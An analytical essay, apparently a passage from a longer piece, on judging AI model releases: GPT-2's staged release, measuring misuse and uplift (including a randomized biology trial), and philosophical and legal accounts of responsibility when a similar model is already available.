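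Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and considered what groups with different levels of skill might do. It found little evidence of misuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), but recognised that the most skilled groups were also the hardest to observe. It also gave four research organisations access to the full model before releasing it publicly. In August, OpenAI said that their findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could change its plan to release the full model.

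This research produced results that forum monitoring could not have. In one Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2 model, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

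By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, then published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model. They pointed out that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to replicate. Gokaslan and Cohen, who were graduate students at Brown University, had to assemble their own training data because OpenAI had not released its dataset. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

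OpenAI said it published the full model in November because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the one before, and publication would help researchers learn to detect its output. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wanted to complete its test of a staged release. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate a model without its help.

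The second of these reasons relies on a moving baseline. The November model scored only 0.19 points higher than the August model, but 0.84 points higher than the May model. Most of that increase came with the August model, and by November it no longer counted against the release.

Staging gave OpenAI time for outside research and a chance to stop if casual misuse became obvious. It could not show how people would use the largest model, because the public had only the smaller ones. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, so little sign of misuse with a weak model was poor evidence about a stronger one. Once the Brown group had published its version, nobody could observe what would have happened if a model of that size had stayed private.

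Nine months may also have been too short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer may not have that long. Stable Diffusion's weights, for example, leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

### Comparing harm before and after a release

Researchers can also check whether crime figures changed after a model's release. This at least uses numbers instead of a general impression that things are fine, but the numbers may have changed for other reasons. For example, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

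Misuse probably did not grow eightfold in six months. Anthropic may have gained users or become better at detecting violations, and it can ban people for using Claude from a country it does not serve. One group can also account for many bans. In its threat report, Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities.

A better method is to compare places or crimes that a model could affect with similar ones that it could not. Suppose A writes well in some languages and badly in others. After its release, fraudulent emails rise from 100 to 150 a month in the languages it writes well, and from 100 to 130 in the others. If emails in both groups of languages would have risen by the same amount without A, then A accounts for about 20 of the extra 50 a month in the languages it writes well.

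This estimate would be too high if criminals had switched from other languages to those A handles well. It would be too low if they also used A for something that works in any language, such as finding victims. The method also requires a harm that happens often enough to measure, so it is useful for fraud but almost useless for an engineered pandemic.

### What a randomized trial can measure

An experiment can supply the missing comparison on a small scale by giving a model to randomly chosen people and withholding it from others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

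The participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using harmless materials, they attempted tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, with language models blocked. The other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. The main measure was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

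| Result | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. People with the models did get further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with the models than without them reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined results across tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

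The trial was too small to settle the main question because so few people in either group succeeded. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and newer models may be more useful. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the trial easier than a real attempt.

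The comparison group is the part of the trial that matters most for decisions about a later model. Its members had no language models, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. The trial therefore estimates what the models of mid-2025 added beyond internet access, not what a new model would add for someone who already has an older one. If the new model were much better, its added effect might not be small even if the effect in the trial was.

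To measure that, researchers would have to give one group A and another group both A and B. If 6% of the first group succeeded and B raised this to 9% in the second, each group would need about 1,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be roughly 16 times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. That trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out the following February. A developer might release another model in that time.

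### When the record should change someone's mind

A quiet record is still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Their probability for the 10% figure should fall from 50% to 43% after three years without a catastrophe, and to 28% after ten. Someone who had predicted a catastrophe within a year should revise their view much more.

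A lack of reported harm is also much stronger evidence against harms that would be frequent and visible than against rare or hidden ones. If someone had predicted that GPT-2 would fill the internet with propaganda within months, OpenAI's failure to find any clear misuse would have been strong evidence against that prediction, but weak evidence about what a skilled intelligence agency might be doing.

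The trial should also lower some estimates. Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the group with language models did not show the expected advantage. Anyone whose fear of the mid-2025 models depended on novices making rapid progress in the laboratory has reason to worry less about them.

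By the same standard, documented harm should raise estimates of other risks. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's threat report describes a group linked to Russian espionage that used AI to rebuild its malicious software automatically whenever security products detected it. Anthropic also reports that individuals and small groups attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required numerous skilled people a year earlier. The company is estimating what those attackers could have done without AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But we also can't observe whether there would have been a biological attack without AI, so someone who takes comfort from the absence of one can't dismiss the cybersecurity cases for lacking that comparison.

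Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A developer could make the wait more informative by stating, when it releases A, what signs of misuse it would expect if A were dangerous, who will look for them and which findings would stop it from releasing B. OpenAI did part of this in August 2019 when it said that misuse of one version of GPT-2 could delay the next, but not how much misuse it would take.

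## Whether prior availability lessens responsibility for a later release

Suppose investigators show that criminals used model B to cause serious harm. B's developer may reply that the criminals would have used an earlier model, A, if B had not existed. Even if that is true, it settles only whether releasing B made the world worse, and not whether B's developer should answer for the harm by accepting blame, paying compensation or helping to repair the damage.

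Blame for an act doesn't depend only on whether the act changed the outcome. A shopkeeper who sells a gun to someone who has just threatened to shoot a neighbour deserves blame, even if the shop next door would have made the same sale. A developer who tested a model carefully and had every reason to think it safe may deserve no blame, even if the model later contributes to a disaster.

### Three ways to divide the same harm

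In the earlier invented figures, A alone adds 4 units of yearly harm, B alone adds 4, and the two together add 5. One way to divide the 5 units is to assign each model the harm that would disappear if it were removed and the other remained. This assigns 1 unit to A and 1 to B, so no one is held responsible for the other 3.

Another is to count in order of release. A came first and added 4, and B then added 1.

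The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the amount each model adds across every possible order. A adds 4 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5, and the same is true of B.

| Method | A's share | B's share | Nobody's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each model from the final world | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Count in order of release | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

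If developers' money or reputation depended on these shares, each method would encourage different behaviour. When models are removed one at a time, A's share falls from 4 to 1 as soon as someone publishes a similar model, so A's developer would gain by encouraging a competitor to publish one.

Counting in order of release rewards the developer who releases second. Two companies with finished models would each rather wait and answer for 1 unit than release first and answer for 4. This might delay both releases, which could help defenders. But a company that cares little about its reputation may release first anyway, and more careful companies can then follow and answer for much less.

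The Shapley value removes the advantage of going second, but it can discourage a release that would do more good than harm. Suppose B's benefits are worth 2 units and releasing it adds 1 unit of harm. A developer who had to answer for 2.5 units of harm would withhold it. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), warns that treating a share of a group's total effect as the effect of one person's act can lead to absurd conclusions. An equal split may still be a fair way to pay for repairs afterwards, but it is a poor guide to whether B's developer should release the model.

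### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer could use the same excuse. Most people wouldn't accept it from the killer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to explain why not.

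Some people who say "it makes no difference" mean that the difference is small. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but no villager would notice what any one bandit took. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

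The principle is a good reply to a developer whose model adds too little risk for tests to detect, but not to the scientist. This is because a bandit who stays at home leaves the village with 100 more beans, whereas a scientist who refuses the job doesn't change the weapons programme.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" may not answer the scientist either. Glover takes up the philosopher David Lyons's argument that the question has to describe the act fully, including the fact that someone else would take the job. The question then becomes "what if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that little would change. Ignoring what other people will do can also be dangerous. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed by one that had kept its weapons.

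Glover thinks looking for side effects is more promising. The scientist could do useful research instead, which his replacement might not have done. His refusal might make the work less respectable among his colleagues, and he could criticise those who do it without seeming a hypocrite. Some side effects build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

The point about useful research matters less for a model that is already finished, but the other points apply to B. A respected developer that withholds B and explains why may make competitors hesitate, while releasing B gives them a precedent. These effects are hard to measure, though, and a small developer may have almost no influence.

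Side effects won't always justify refusing. Glover accepts that a scientist whom nobody listens to, and who has a large family and little chance of other work, might be right to take the job. He also considers a principle he takes from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that one should not take part in lies even if they come to dominate the world. Glover objects that a person who follows this principle may keep their own hands clean while leaving other people worse off. If B would do a great deal of good and almost no additional harm, a developer who refused on this principle to release it would deprive people of that good. Glover says we can admire someone who refuses on principle and still think the refusal was a mistake.

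### When people cause harm together

Parfit wanted to explain how people can act wrongly even if none of them makes a noticeable difference. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims too slightly for any victim to notice, but together they cause severe pain. In 1984, he argued that each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering.

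He applied the same idea to two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Given the other's shot, neither man's shot made the victim worse off, but together they killed him. If this is the right way to think about A and B, B's developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that A alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

Parfit later gave up this explanation. In *What We Together Do* (1988), which he describes as a very rough draft, he writes that "the mistake was mine". He still says that the two men together act wrongly, since the victim would have lived if neither had fired. But he no longer says that this makes each man's act wrong when judged only by its actual effects.

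Parfit treats blame as a separate question, which depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and he sees no injustice in punishing each as much as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made the other likely to fire. If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, Parfit says blame depends on why they fired. They may deserve it if, for example, they were trying to shield each other from responsibility.

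Developers rarely want anyone to misuse their models, but their responsibility for a release can still differ. A developer that first confirmed that an equally dangerous model was already public has a better excuse than one that released without checking, even if such a model was in fact public. A developer that had told its rivals it would match any release can't treat the earlier release as something it had no part in.

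Even people who accept Parfit's original explanation need a way to decide how much each person is responsible for. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that there is no easy, practical way to work out responsibility for one act from the total effects of many. The three ways of dividing 5 units of harm support this objection.

### When someone else would take the job

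MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends, within limits, the kind of reasoning Glover's scientist used. He argues that if a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. Similarly, someone who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of the salary may do more good than harm. Another engineer would otherwise have taken the job, probably caused at least as much pollution and given away much less.

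MacAskill's most persuasive example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. Anyone who thinks working for an immoral organisation is always wrong has to explain why people admire him.

But MacAskill doesn't excuse everything that someone else would have done. He rejects careers such as contract killing, even for a person who would donate the money. He is most comfortable when the person does no more harm than their replacement would have done and leaves none of the victims worse off. If different people get hurt, he wants the harm to be an unintended side effect. If the person also does at least as much harm as the replacement would have, they must produce a much greater benefit.

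A developer could make a similar argument for publishing a model with unusually good safeguards before a careless rival releases its own. But only one person can hold a job, while A and B can both be public. If B replaced A, the added harm would stay at 4 units, but in the example it rises to 5. The argument therefore works only to the extent that B draws people away from A or leads a rival to cancel a similar release.

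A cancelled release can have further effects. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises comparing a worker with only one replacement, because each replacement sets off others. The person who would have taken the job does something else, perhaps displacing another worker. A rival that gives up on its version of B might likewise move its staff to something more dangerous.

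The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted this reasoning, later warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people need much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that being replaceable means having little impact. That seems at least as true of a company deciding whether to publish a model.

### How the law treats several sufficient causes

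In most injury cases, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test, called but-for causation, gives a strange result if two companies each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Each company could argue that the other's fire would have burned down the house anyway, so the owner would get nothing.

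American courts can hold a wrongdoer liable for harm even if another cause would have been enough to produce it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) explains that *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. P. & S. St. M. R.R. Co.* has long stood for this principle. In that case, a property owner blamed a fire started by a railway's locomotive, while the railway blamed other fires of unknown origin. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges consult, adopted this approach in section 27 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause".

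Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI companies through an example about asbestos. A worker is exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. He would have avoided the cancer only if at least four of the mines had protected him, so each company can say that its own failure made no difference. Some courts would nevertheless hold every company liable.

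Not every case with several causes works this way. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts prefers the ordinary but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. Section 27 also doesn't settle how much each party pays. Sebok writes in *Damages* that a later provision makes two wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages when their acts cause harm at the same time, and deals separately with cases in which one of the causes was innocent. So it could matter whether A's release was wrongful.

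The comparison with AI models is also imperfect. The worker breathed asbestos at all five mines, but a criminal may have used only model B. Model A was then an alternative that played no part in the crime, unlike either of two fires that burn together. Section 27 would fit better if the criminal had used both models and either would have been enough.

The criminal's choice also complicates matters, because a mine exposes its workers directly, while a model hurts someone only after another person decides to misuse it. Showing that B contributed to the crime would not by itself make its developer liable. A court would probably also ask whether the developer was careless and whether it should have foreseen the misuse. A's availability could help the developer here, because releasing B may have been more reasonable if it added little danger.

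A developer that weakens its own safeguards after a rival does so may be in a worse legal position. Williams and colleagues point out that adopting the safeguards showed that the developer knew about the risk, so it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. They don't offer a full legal analysis. The asbestos and fire cases give good reason to doubt that "they could have used A" is a complete defence, but the cases don't show that courts would usually hold B's developer liable.

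### Judging one release and judging a rule

A release can be the right choice for one developer even if the rule that recommends it is bad. Suppose A and B do the same harm as before, and each also brings 2 units of benefit whether or not the other is public. The table shows the harm minus the benefits.

| | B released | B withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A released | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| A withheld | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0 |

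Once model A is public, releasing model B reduces the net harm from 2 to 1, so B's developer should release it if one judges only that decision. But there would have been no harm if both developers had kept their models private. A rule that lets each developer release whenever its rival does can therefore lead to a net harm of 1, which a rule keeping both models private would prevent.

Parfit takes a case with this structure from Donald Regan's work on cooperation. He explains that your choice is part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. Each of us may therefore do the best we can, given what the other does, while together we do worse than we could have.

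This doesn't mean that B's developer should always act as if everyone were following the better rule. If A is already public and nobody can withdraw it, withholding B leaves the net harm at 2. Parfit warns that ignoring what others actually do can be disastrous.

The calculation is different while A is still private. If B's developer thinks there is an even chance that A's developer will withhold A, withholding B leads to an average net harm of 1, and releasing B leads to 1.5. Withholding B is better whenever the chance that A's developer will withhold A is above one in three. The possibility of A's release is therefore a much weaker excuse for releasing B than the fact that A is already out. A developer that could ask its rival about its plans also has little excuse for guessing.

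A government writing a rule can influence both decisions, so it should compare all four outcomes in the table, not just the two that remain after A's release. It could forbid both releases in advance but still allow B's if someone releases A anyway. It would then need to penalise A's developer heavily enough to remove any advantage from releasing first, and perhaps make B's developer contribute to defences against both models. Otherwise each company would have a reason to hope that the other broke the rule.
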